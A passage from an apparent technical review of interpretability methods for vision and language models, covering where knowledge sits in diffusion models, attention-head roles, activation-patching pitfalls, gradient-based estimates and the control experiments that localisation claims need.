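| Open-Journey | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | varies with the caption | varies with the caption | varies with the caption |

In every model, a small group of layers controlled the attribute, but its location varied between models. In DeepFloyd, the location also varied between two facts of the same kind. The layers for the British monarch began at layer 6, and those for the US president began at layer 12.

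The locations match in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Open-Journey, but Open-Journey is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion and started from its trained layers. The match therefore shows only that fine-tuning did not move the locations. This is a much weaker claim than the one Basu and colleagues draw from it, that architecture seems to matter more than training data.

The two methods also give conflicting results on a single model. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, causal tracing suggested that cross-attention layers were mostly unimportant, but LocoGen could remove a style by changing two of them. Both results can be true if several cross-attention layers have to work together. Restoring one layer is then not enough, but disrupting two can remove the style, as in the earlier toy network where both heads were required. Comparing models is therefore only meaningful if the same method was used on each.

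In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested one method in three newer models that use transformers in place of the UNet. They ranked each model's blocks by how much the relevant words contributed to the picture through attention, then gave the top blocks a neutral caption to check that the content disappeared. The method worked in all three models, but the locations differed. Knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX, animals were harder to remove than celebrities, places or copyrighted characters, which suggests that knowledge about animals is spread over more blocks. Locations varied even within PixArt-α, where removing Picasso's style typically required changing the caption in 6 to 8 blocks and removing Van Gogh's required about 12.

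### Head roles in two sizes of vision transformer

The best recent evidence about heads comes from *Pruning as a Lens* (Książek, Włodarczyk and colleagues, 2026). They compared two sizes of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. The smaller model, ViT-S, has 72 heads, and ViT-B has 144. For each head, they treated the attention between patches as a network and computed which patches the head grouped together.

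Two roles were distinctive enough to define by a rule. "Convolutional" heads group patches into horizontal or vertical stripes. "Router" heads treat nearly all patches alike, except for a few isolated ones. A head had to show this pattern on at least 75% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to count as a router. Other heads pick out shapes, objects or parts of objects.

| Heads | ViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
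| Convolutional | 6 of 72 | 9 of 144 |
| Router | 11 of 72 | 17 of 144 |
| Router, in versions with registers | 8 of 72 | 21 of 144 |

The convolutional heads were in layers 1 to 4 (counting from zero) in both model sizes, and most routers were in the first two layers. So the same types of role recur at roughly the same depth. This may be partly because Meta trained both models to imitate the same larger one.

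The last row of the table covers models trained with registers, which are four extra positions where the network can store information about the whole picture. These models also have routers, but mostly in different heads. Only two heads in ViT-S and six in ViT-B were routers both with and without registers. If routers were placed at random, we would expect overlaps of about 1.2 and 2.5, and higher numbers if we account for how many routers are in the first two layers. In ViT-B, head 2 in layer 7 met the rule on 97.5% of photographs in the version with registers and on 0.01% in the version without. We would expect these results if the same role recurs across models but different heads perform it.

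These roles describe how heads attend, so finding the same roles in two models doesn't show that the heads have the same effects. Książek and colleagues measured the effects of removing heads, but only in networks they had already pruned to a few heads and trained further. They also repeated the pruning with three random seeds, but always started from the same pretrained weights, so they didn't test separately pretrained copies of a model. Still, when they trained the pruned ViT-B to imitate the original, the three runs agreed on at most 4 of the 24 heads to keep.

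### Pathways in three vision-language models

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) compared causal effects directly in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, though for whole groups of positions instead of single heads. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, and asked whether information goes straight from the image to the final position, where the answer appears, or passes through the words of the question first.

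The researchers took pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers, and patched the image, question or final positions from one run into the other. In Qwen3-VL, patching the question positions had no effect when the task was to name an object, so that information went directly from the image to the final position. When the task was to say how two objects were arranged, patching the question positions in every layer determined the answer in 98% of cases with drawn shapes and 91% with photographs. When the task was to say where a single object was, the information went directly for drawn shapes and through the question positions for photographs.

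InternVL3.5 showed the same pattern with somewhat weaker effects. LLaVA-1.5 did too, except that it located drawn shapes through the question as well. The pattern also held in the larger 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL.

The models differed much more when Salazar and colleagues blocked the question positions from attending to the image. The table shows accuracy before and after.

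| Task and pictures | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object, drawn shapes | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 24.5% |
| Locate the object, drawn shapes | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 75.8% → 26.3% |
| Relate two objects, drawn shapes | 100% → 89.5% | 100% → 63.0% | 28.5% → 24.8% |
| Locate the object, COCO photographs | 55.6% → 38.6% | 51.9% → 36.9% | 46.4% → 25.3% |
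| Relate two objects, COCO photographs | 76.8% → 49.3% | 73.9% → 50.5% | 55.2% → 29.1% |

The losses were fairly similar on photographs but not on drawn shapes. On shapes, LLaVA fell in every row to about the level it reached with no image, even for object naming, where patching had suggested that the question positions played no part. Its small loss on relating two shapes means little because it could barely do that task to begin with. Patching seems to support the claim that these models share two pathways, but the claim that they depend on them to the same degree doesn't look sound.

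### Which descriptions have carried over

No evidence here suggests that a head's number in one model will identify the equivalent head in another, and an effect's exact layer has carried over reliably only between closely related models. The size of an effect and the number of components involved have varied considerably, even when researchers used the same method on each model. Broader features have recurred across models: the concepts that networks represent, the types of role that heads have, the rough depth at which some roles appear, and the routes that information takes between groups of positions.

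This is partly because broad descriptions are easier to satisfy. "Some late heads carry evidence about the animal to the class token" is probably true of almost any vision transformer that classifies animals from its class token, because only attention can move that evidence there. It would be more informative to claim that one or two heads in the last layers account for at least half of the cat-minus-dog difference in every retrained copy of a ViT-B. Retraining the model could easily show that this claim is false, but nobody seems to have tried.

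## Whether an intervention shows how the model normally works

Even if the same intervention changed the answer in every retrained ViT-B, it might not show how those networks recognise cats. An intervention puts a network into a partly artificial state, and the output depends on that state as well as on the component. The network may therefore produce the changed answer in a way that it never uses on an ordinary photograph.

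### The replacement value

Removing a component means putting something else in its place, and the choice of replacement can change which component looks most important. In the invented example below, head A adds 6 points to the cat-minus-dog difference on cat photographs and 4 on dog photographs. Head B adds 2 points on cat photographs and −2 on dog photographs.

| Replacement for the head's output on a cat photograph | Points lost, head A | Points lost, head B |
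|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 2 |
| Average over cats and dogs | 1 | 2 |
| Output on a dog photograph | 2 | 4 |

Zero ablation ranks A first because it also removes the 5 points that A adds on average, whichever animal the picture shows. The other two methods leave that average in place and rank B first, because B's output depends more on the animal.

Researchers documented such disagreements in language models before anyone had studied them much in image models. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways to corrupt a prompt. One was the common method of adding random noise to the vectors for its key words, and the other was replacing those words, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they restored the original activations of several neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. With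 noise, the effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16. This peak was two to five times as high as the one with replaced words, which was barely visible.

The researchers suspected that noise disrupts how the model works as well as removing information. In the indirect object task, certain heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. On ordinary prompts, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads attended to the other name in the same way, but under noise they split their attention between the two (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the whole logit difference after the swap, but only about half of it after noise.

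Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that noise inflates the results. On some arithmetic tasks, replacing words gave the sharper peak. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker than researchers originally used.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested a published circuit for the indirect object task, which originally recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They varied whether they ablated components or connections, whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt, and whether they treated all word positions alike. Depending on the combination, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%.

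Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so they knew what it computed. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one of its connections only for each character's position, which doesn't depend on what the text says. Setting that connection to zero destroys the position information, so a circuit found by zero ablation must include the connection. If its value is instead replaced with the one from another text, the position information stays the same, so a circuit found that way can leave the connection out. Three search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they made none when the researchers judged them against the circuit that matched the replacement value the methods used.

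A vision transformer also adds the same position vectors to every picture. Zeroing a head can therefore disrupt how it handles position, while swapping in its output from another picture may not. Both results are valid, but only the swap's result is specific to what differs between the two pictures.

### Corrupting a picture

Image researchers also have to choose how to corrupt an image, because images have no equivalent of replacing one word. The usual ways to corrupt a photograph of a cat remove different information.

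| Change to the picture | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Grey paint over the cat | Face, fur and colour | Leaves the background and a cat-shaped outline |
| Blur | Fine detail, such as whiskers | Leaves colours, layout and rough shape |
| Random noise | Faint detail | Leaves strong edges and adds speckle |
| Inpainting (filling the gap with plausible background) | The whole cat | Leaves the background and may leave a shadow |
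| A photograph of a dog | The cat and its surroundings | Adds a dog in another pose and place |

Blurring would be a poor way to find a head that responds to a cat's outline, because much of the outline survives. It would work better for a head that responds to fur. A head's apparent importance can therefore depend on which cue it uses.

Inpainting gives the most natural-looking result, but it hides any reliance on the background. Suppose one head adds 3 points to the "zebra" score because it responds to stripes, and another adds 2 points because it responds to savannah. If software paints out the zebra and leaves the savannah, patching gives an effect of 3 for the first head and 0 for the second. If the experimenter keeps the zebra and replaces the savannah with a car park, the effects are 0 and 2. Someone who ran only the first experiment could wrongly conclude that the network recognises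 zebras by their stripes alone.

The class circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found using inpainted photographs have this limitation. Maliha and Hougen did roughly the opposite, covering the background to find heads that depend on it. A full account of either network would need both kinds of image.

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, object more generally to judging a patch's importance by changing the picture. Deleting one patch of a cat may have little effect because neighbouring patches carry similar evidence. Pasting one patch into a blank picture doesn't work well either, because it removes the context the network would normally combine with the patch.

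Their alternative changes activations instead of pixels. They run the network on the photograph and on a blank picture, then insert the activations from one small area of the photograph into the blank run, in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. The class score then measures that area's importance. Inserting a single patch worked worst, and they settled on blocks of 3 × 3 patches. Inserting activations in every layer also worked less well, probably because by the last layers each patch contains information from the whole picture.

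Izadi and colleagues also varied the blank picture, trying black, white, the average colour, random noise and blurred noise in four large vision transformers. The resulting maps predicted about equally well how removing or restoring parts of the photograph would change the score, though they differed modestly in how often the highest-scoring point fell on the object. This is evidence that the corruption method doesn't always matter. But all five blanks remove the entire photograph, so the comparison doesn't show whether blurring a cat and painting it out would give the same results. It also measured only the quality of maps of the picture, not whether the same attention heads would rank highest.

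### Internal states that no picture produces

Inserting the activations from a cat's ear into one corner of a blank image's activations creates an internal state that would not normally occur in the network. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an internal state divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce.

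Even swaps between natural inputs can create such states. Suppose a network's states for cats fill a circle of radius 1 in two dimensions. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustively swapping coordinates must eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

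They then tested three common methods. One adds the average difference between two groups of activations, and another rewrites activations with a sparse autoencoder. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a transformation of the activations so that swapping one part of the result changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. All three produced states that differed from natural ones by more than a baseline calculated from natural states alone. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

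Swapping a whole head between photographs is a milder case. If Joseph inserted a value from a dog photograph, the value itself was natural, but the rest of the network was processing a different picture. Perhaps no single photograph would produce that combination.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and an intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then

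W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and nothing that reads the result can detect the change. The network may also respond only to whether a value is positive or negative, in which case an unusual combination of sizes makes no difference. Whether divergence is harmful therefore depends on the claim. The vector v could still mislead someone who wanted to know what each individual weight in W contributes.

Divergence is more serious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. Grant and colleagues built a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its total input is positive. The network answers "A" if the outputs add up to more than zero. Classes A and B each have two natural inputs, and the intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a class B state.

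| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention changes the answers for both B inputs to "A", as intended. On the first input it works through unit 3, which no natural input activates. On the second it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural A. Someone who looked only at the answers would count both results as equally good evidence of how the network normally works.

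As a check, they suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The effect then disappears, and they conclude that it came from divergence. The check is less convincing than it looks, because in this network the nearest mixture is the midpoint between the two A states, which gives a sum of 0. The check therefore also removes the effect on the second B input, where the intervention had worked through an ordinary unit.

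A divergent state can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces "A" when a separate context signal is weak, but a third answer when that signal is moderately strong. Normally, the signal would have to be stronger to produce that third answer. Testing the intervention in only one context would not reveal this difference.

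The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is for methods that train the intervention, such as DAS. They add a penalty during training:

penalty = ½ · ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ · cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the altered state, h* is the average of natural states with the properties the intervention is meant to produce, and cos is cosine similarity. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without making the intervention less successful. In a small artificial task, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance to natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of interventions still had the intended effect. These interventions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

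They acknowledge that the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that a small shift can still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty wouldn't help when an experimenter swaps a head's output, because that involves no training. The experimenter could still measure how unusual the resulting states are in later layers, and check whether the swap activates any units that are inactive on both photographs.

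### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

A component's activation can carry several kinds of information in different directions, so researchers sometimes patch one direction and leave the rest alone. To patch from a dog photograph into a cat photograph along a direction v of length 1, they compute

new activation = cat activation + (p_dog − p_cat) · v

where p_dog and p_cat measure how far each activation extends along v. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes how this can produce a convincing result from a direction the model doesn't normally use.

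Suppose, to illustrate the problem, that an activation has just two coordinates. The first is 1 for the cat and −1 for the dog, but no later block uses it, so it is disconnected. The second is 0 for both animals, so it is dormant, but changing it would change the cat-minus-dog difference by three times as much. The cat's activation is therefore (1, 0) and the dog's is (−1, 0).

| Patched from dog into cat | Activation afterwards | Change in cat − dog |
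|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 |

Along the diagonal, the cat is at 0.71 and the dog is at −0.71. The patch closes this gap of 1.41 by subtracting 1 from both of the cat's coordinates. This affects the output because it changes the second coordinate, even though the animals differ only in the first. Patching the entire activation has no effect because it changes only the first coordinate.

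The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which of two names comes first in the indirect object task, one in an MLP block that contributes little to the task and one in the residual stream. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

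| Patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect in the MLP block but almost none of it in the residual stream. This dependence on the disconnected part is especially likely in MLP blocks. GPT-2 small's blocks reduce 3,072 internal values to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the internal dimensions are disconnected. ViT-B's MLP blocks are the same size.

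Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores. A good direction may therefore have a disconnected part, and it isn't an illusion just because removing that part weakens its effect.

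They support this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore x, and the third value clearly carries it. Patching the third value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third value's direction and patch again, the output is only 1.8, so the test appears to reject the correct answer.

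This calculation depends on how the vector is scaled. Removing the disconnected part leaves a shorter vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they patch along it without restoring its length to 1. If the length is restored, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes the test. But the misleading direction, which combines the first two hidden values, also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction left after the disconnected part is removed. The test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, so the example is weak evidence for either side.

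Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is more persuasive. The patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original researchers anticipated this objection. They argue that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a patch that consistently removes almost half the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

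Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion" and say such directions reflect how the network really represents information. Both sides accept that an MLP block could contain two signals that normally cancel. Even if it does, patching the direction disturbs one signal without the other, so the patch doesn't show what the block normally contributes. The contrast between 46.7% for the direction and −8% for the whole block is good evidence that the block normally contributes very little.

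Swapping a head's entire output, as Joseph may have done, avoids this problem because the experimenter doesn't choose a direction. Steering along an average difference between real activations, as Żukowska and colleagues did with words added to photographs, is also less prone to it, because a coordinate that is the same in both sets of pictures contributes nothing to the average difference. A direction trained to change the output can include such a coordinate. Average differences can still go wrong in other ways, as the three-unit network shows.

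### Estimating effects from gradients

Large searches often estimate the effects of swaps with attribution patching, the gradient method that EAP applies to connections. The estimate is accurate only if the output would change at a constant rate throughout the swap.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse what happens when the rate changes. If δ is the change in the activation, g the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, then

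true effect ≈ g · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ

Attribution patching uses only the first term, and their correction adds the second. For larger changes, they divide the swap into several steps and correct each one. The invented score 4 × (1 − e^(−a)) illustrates why this can be necessary. It rises quickly and then levels off as the activation a increases from 0.

| Change in a | True effect | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Three-step correction |
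|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 12.0 | −6.0 | 3.0 |

One correction removes most of the error for the small change, but for the large change it overshoots so far that the effect appears to have the opposite sign.

Zhang and Wang found both outcomes in language models. They measured the true effects by patching the components exactly. For each method, they then averaged the error on the five components with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects.

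| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works very well for some tasks, but on factual recall the error is still about half the range after five steps. In Pythia-410M, a single step made the estimates much worse.

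Errors this large can cause researchers to miss an important head. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised it to 12th.

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, whereas earlier fixes had focused on the non-linear function at the component itself. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component alone were worse than no correction.

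They also propose a warning score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. The score is 0.5 and 1.5 for the two rows of the invented example. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that inaccurate. The score is still useful because the experimenter can spend the extra computation on the flagged components.

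This matters for searches over thousands of channels or connections, but not for single heads, which take little compute to patch exactly. Plain EAP did little better than chance at finding class circuits in vision transformers, and the warning score could help show whether inaccurate gradients were the reason. The correction was tested only on language models, so it is still unknown whether it works as well on images.

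### Information that is readable but unused

Researchers often support a localisation claim by training a linear probe on the component. But in the vision transformer that Huang and Chang trained to count shapes, what probes could read often did not match what patching could change.

In the last layers, probes could read the total from the shape patches, but swapping those patches had no effect. This is partly due to the network's design, because nothing can move information from the patches to the class token after the last attention stage. The patches can still contain the total because attention also spreads information among them, and even patches of empty background contained it.

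In the middle layers, by contrast, swapping one shape's vector could change the model's answer even when probes couldn't reliably read the total from that vector. Further tests suggest that these vectors contain part of the information about the total. In one, the source picture had three shapes and the target had only the rectangle. Inserting the rectangle's vector from the source raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 7 and 8, but never to 3. In another, the source had four shapes. Inserting the vectors for the rectangle and one square raised the answer from 1 to 3 in layers 6 and 7, but only to 2 in layer 8, and left it at 1 in later layers. Inserting a second square's vector as well never raised the answer to 4.

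These results could arise if a shape's vector recorded only whether another shape was nearby. The vector would then influence the count without determining it. A probe trained to predict the total from that vector would do badly, though one trained to detect nearby shapes might do well. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. Poor decoding therefore shows only that this kind of probe can't recover this particular quantity.

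Joseph proposes training probes on the patch to the right of the Border Collie. If a probe could read "cat" and "dog" there, the patch would contain that information, but the network might never use it. Swapping the patch's vector at each layer would show whether the network's answer depends on it. As in the counting network, the answer could well depend on the vector in the middle layers but not at the end.

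### Whether control shows where a behaviour is

If a component is responsible for a behaviour, changing that component should be a good way to change the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, list many studies in which researchers checked their conclusions this way. In one, researchers identified "knowledge neurons" for particular facts, then confirmed them by showing that turning the neurons up or down made the model more or less likely to output the corresponding fact.

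They tested the assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They traced each fact by corrupting its subject with noise, then restoring MLP blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time, to see which layers recovered the fact. They then used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP block, to make the model state something false. If a fact is stored where tracing suggests, editing should work best there.

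Tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where researchers normally apply ROME to this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, tracing effect and editing success were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

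One reason for caution is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues found the same general result with other editing methods, models and ways of localising facts. Among the several editing goals they tried, tracing was most informative when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite the noise, which closely resembles what tracing measures. Even then, the choice of layer mattered far more.

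The tracing results may have been unreliable. Zhang and Nanda found that the apparent location of a fact can depend on whether the experimenter adds noise or replaces words, and that restoring several layers together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. A successful edit also doesn't show that the edited block stored the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit of the weights, so such an edit can work through a dormant pathway.

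Wu and colleagues give successful control more weight. They judge an explanation by how often interventions produce the output it predicts, and consider it faithful for a set of interventions if all of them do. This test is much stricter than showing that one edit works, because the explanation has to predict the results of many different swaps. But the three-unit network would also pass it on both B inputs, even though one of them used a pathway that is normally silent.

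Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the chosen component was necessary, that it was the best place to edit, or that stronger localisation leads to better edits. Comparing it with edits elsewhere can provide some of that evidence. Basu and colleagues did this in Stable Diffusion, where edits worked in the layer that tracing had picked out but not in later ones. Żukowska and colleagues steered random connections for comparison with their circuits. Joseph's flip has no such comparison, so it shows that head 4 can control the answer on that picture, but not that the network normally relies on head 4 more than on other heads.

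## Controls and replication that a localisation claim needs

If patching one head changes a model's label for an image from cat to dog, the head may still have little to do with distinguishing cats from dogs. Any disturbance of that size might have changed the label, or the patch might impair recognition of everything. Ruling out each explanation requires a separate comparison.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
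|---|---|
| Patch other heads in the same layer, with changes of the same size | Any disturbance would do |
| Measure other classes and overall accuracy | The patch causes general damage |
| Apply the change at several strengths | The picture was already close to flipping |
| Run the same search on a network with random weights | The method finds structure in any network |
| Remove several heads together | The head seems unimportant only because others do the same job |

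The first four controls guard against giving a head too much credit, and the last guards against giving it too little.

All five assume that the code changes the intended component. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that a program meant to remove heads from GPT-2 small did not isolate them. It zeroed a slice of the attention output after the output matrix had mixed the heads, so each slice contained part of every head's output. When Huang instead zeroed the heads' values before the mixing, the effects across the 144 heads had almost no correlation with the original ones (0.057), and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different. Joseph patched z, which comes before the mixing, so her experiment avoids this mistake.

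### Other heads as a comparison

Head 4 has only 11 neighbours in its layer. If all 12 heads were interchangeable, head 4 would have the largest average effect about 8% of the time (1 in 12), so outranking every neighbour isn't enough to meet the usual 5% significance level. Adding the heads from the previous two layers gives 35 comparisons and lowers that chance to about 3%. But those heads also act through later layers, so they are not quite the same kind of component.

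Some heads write longer vectors into the class token than others, and a longer vector can change the answer more. Suppose patching head 4 changes its output by a vector of length 6 and moves the cat-minus-dog difference by 1.2, while patching head 7 changes its output by a vector of length 2 and moves the difference by 0.5. Head 4 has the larger total effect, but head 7 has more effect per unit of length (0.25 against 0.2). Both figures are worth reporting, because the total effect shows how much the network depends on the head, and the effect per unit of length shows whether the head's output is especially relevant to cats and dogs.

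Random vectors of the same length are a much easier comparison to beat. The class token has 768 dimensions, so a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the one that separates the cat score from the dog score. Its typical effect is only about 1/28 of the largest effect a vector of that length could have (√768 ≈ 28), so almost any trained head would look unusually important in comparison.

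A single random set of heads can also be a misleading control. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) tested 12 sets of 100 heads in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. Different scoring methods had selected these sets for attending to the relevant part of a picture. In one test, they showed the model four photographs in a grid and forced the heads to attend to just one. They measured the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right photograph, minus the probability when the heads attended to a wrong one. They compared each set with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer.

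Individual random sets of heads scored from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the 12 selected sets clearly beat its random sets. Two earlier studies of such heads each used only one random set. If a study's random set happened to score −0.34, nearly any other heads would have looked important by comparison.

Their second test gave a much clearer result. They blocked the heads from attending to the image and measured how much more the probability of the correct answer fell when the picture showed the object than when it didn't. The two best sets scored 0.12 and 0.13. The 250 random sets compared with each averaged about zero, and the selected sets were 17 to 19 standard deviations above that average. The model needed those heads, even though forcing their attention moved the answer no more than forcing the attention of random heads did.

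### Damage to everything else

Blocking a head that matters for every class will also affect tabbies, so an effect on tabbies could reflect general damage. Kadir and Sonntag tested this explanation by blocking groups of heads whose loss should cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 400 heads. These groups scored at most 0.025 on the second test, so general damage can't explain the results of the two best sets.

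Huang's results were less favourable. The task was to complete a repeated sequence of four words. Huang chose the five most important heads using 100 examples and measured their effects on another 100. Removing a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about 34%. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

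Huang then removed the same heads and measured the effect on simple addition. Removing them hurt copying more than addition, by 0.139, but removing random sets of heads produced a gap at least as large about 8% of the time. In a larger run with 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27% of the time. The heads clearly matter for copying, but there is little sign that they are specific to it. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where removing a head changes the input to almost everything that follows. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the chosen heads did pass the specificity test.

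Accuracy would have been useless for this comparison. GPT-2 small got none of the additions right to begin with, so damage could not have lowered its score. An image researcher would have the same problem if they checked for general damage on classes that the network already recognises badly. Recording all 1,000 logits on ordinary photographs of many classes is safer, and it takes no more runs of the network than measuring accuracy.

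### Strength, and removing heads together

An experimenter can vary the strength of the intervention by adding only a fraction λ of the change to the head's output. Plotting the cat-minus-dog difference against λ shows whether a flip depended on a narrow margin. For a last-layer head, we should expect a nearly straight line anyway because so little computation follows, so a smooth response there is only weak evidence of a mechanism.

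Very strong interventions can also hide real differences between heads. Kadir and Sonntag forced attention onto the chosen photograph by adding 10,000 to its scores and subtracting 10,000 from the rest, the default in earlier work. In a small trial at lower strength, several of the selected sets of heads did seem to differ from random sets.

Joint removal works differently in layer 11, the last layer, because no later attention head can compensate for the loss of head 4. Other heads in the layer may supply the same evidence about the cat, but they do so whether or not head 4 is removed. Removing the layer's heads in growing groups would show how the evidence is divided among them. If removing head 4 changes the difference by 1 and removing all 12 heads changes it by 8, head 4 accounts for about an eighth of the heads' combined effect.

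Each group needs a random group of the same size for comparison. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) does this in language models, removing up to half of all heads and averaging over five random groups at each size. Five groups give a reasonable average but are too few to show how widely random groups vary, which was the main problem in Qwen3-VL.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability research needs a similar check. They propose running the whole method on networks with the same architecture but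 random weights, which can't contain a learned mechanism, and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random networks. With 20 of them the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 5%.

Three tests compared linear probes on trained language models with probes on random versions of the same networks. In BERT, probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing, but no layer did reliably better than 100 random versions of the network. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The third test used Pythia-160M to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and probes still explained about 38% after the last random layer. The trained network's final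 layers did clearly better than the random ones.

Much of the information is already present in the input and survives a pass through random layers, so these results don't mean that the trained layers lack it. Likewise, a probe for "grass" would probably do well in an untrained vision transformer, because the green colour of the patches is already in the input image.

Other methods do better on this test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran a search for interpretable features on untrained versions of three language models. In two of them, none of 175 features reached the study's threshold, while in the third, Mistral 7B, 11 did. The study used only one set of random weights per model, so it can't show how much these counts vary from one set to another.

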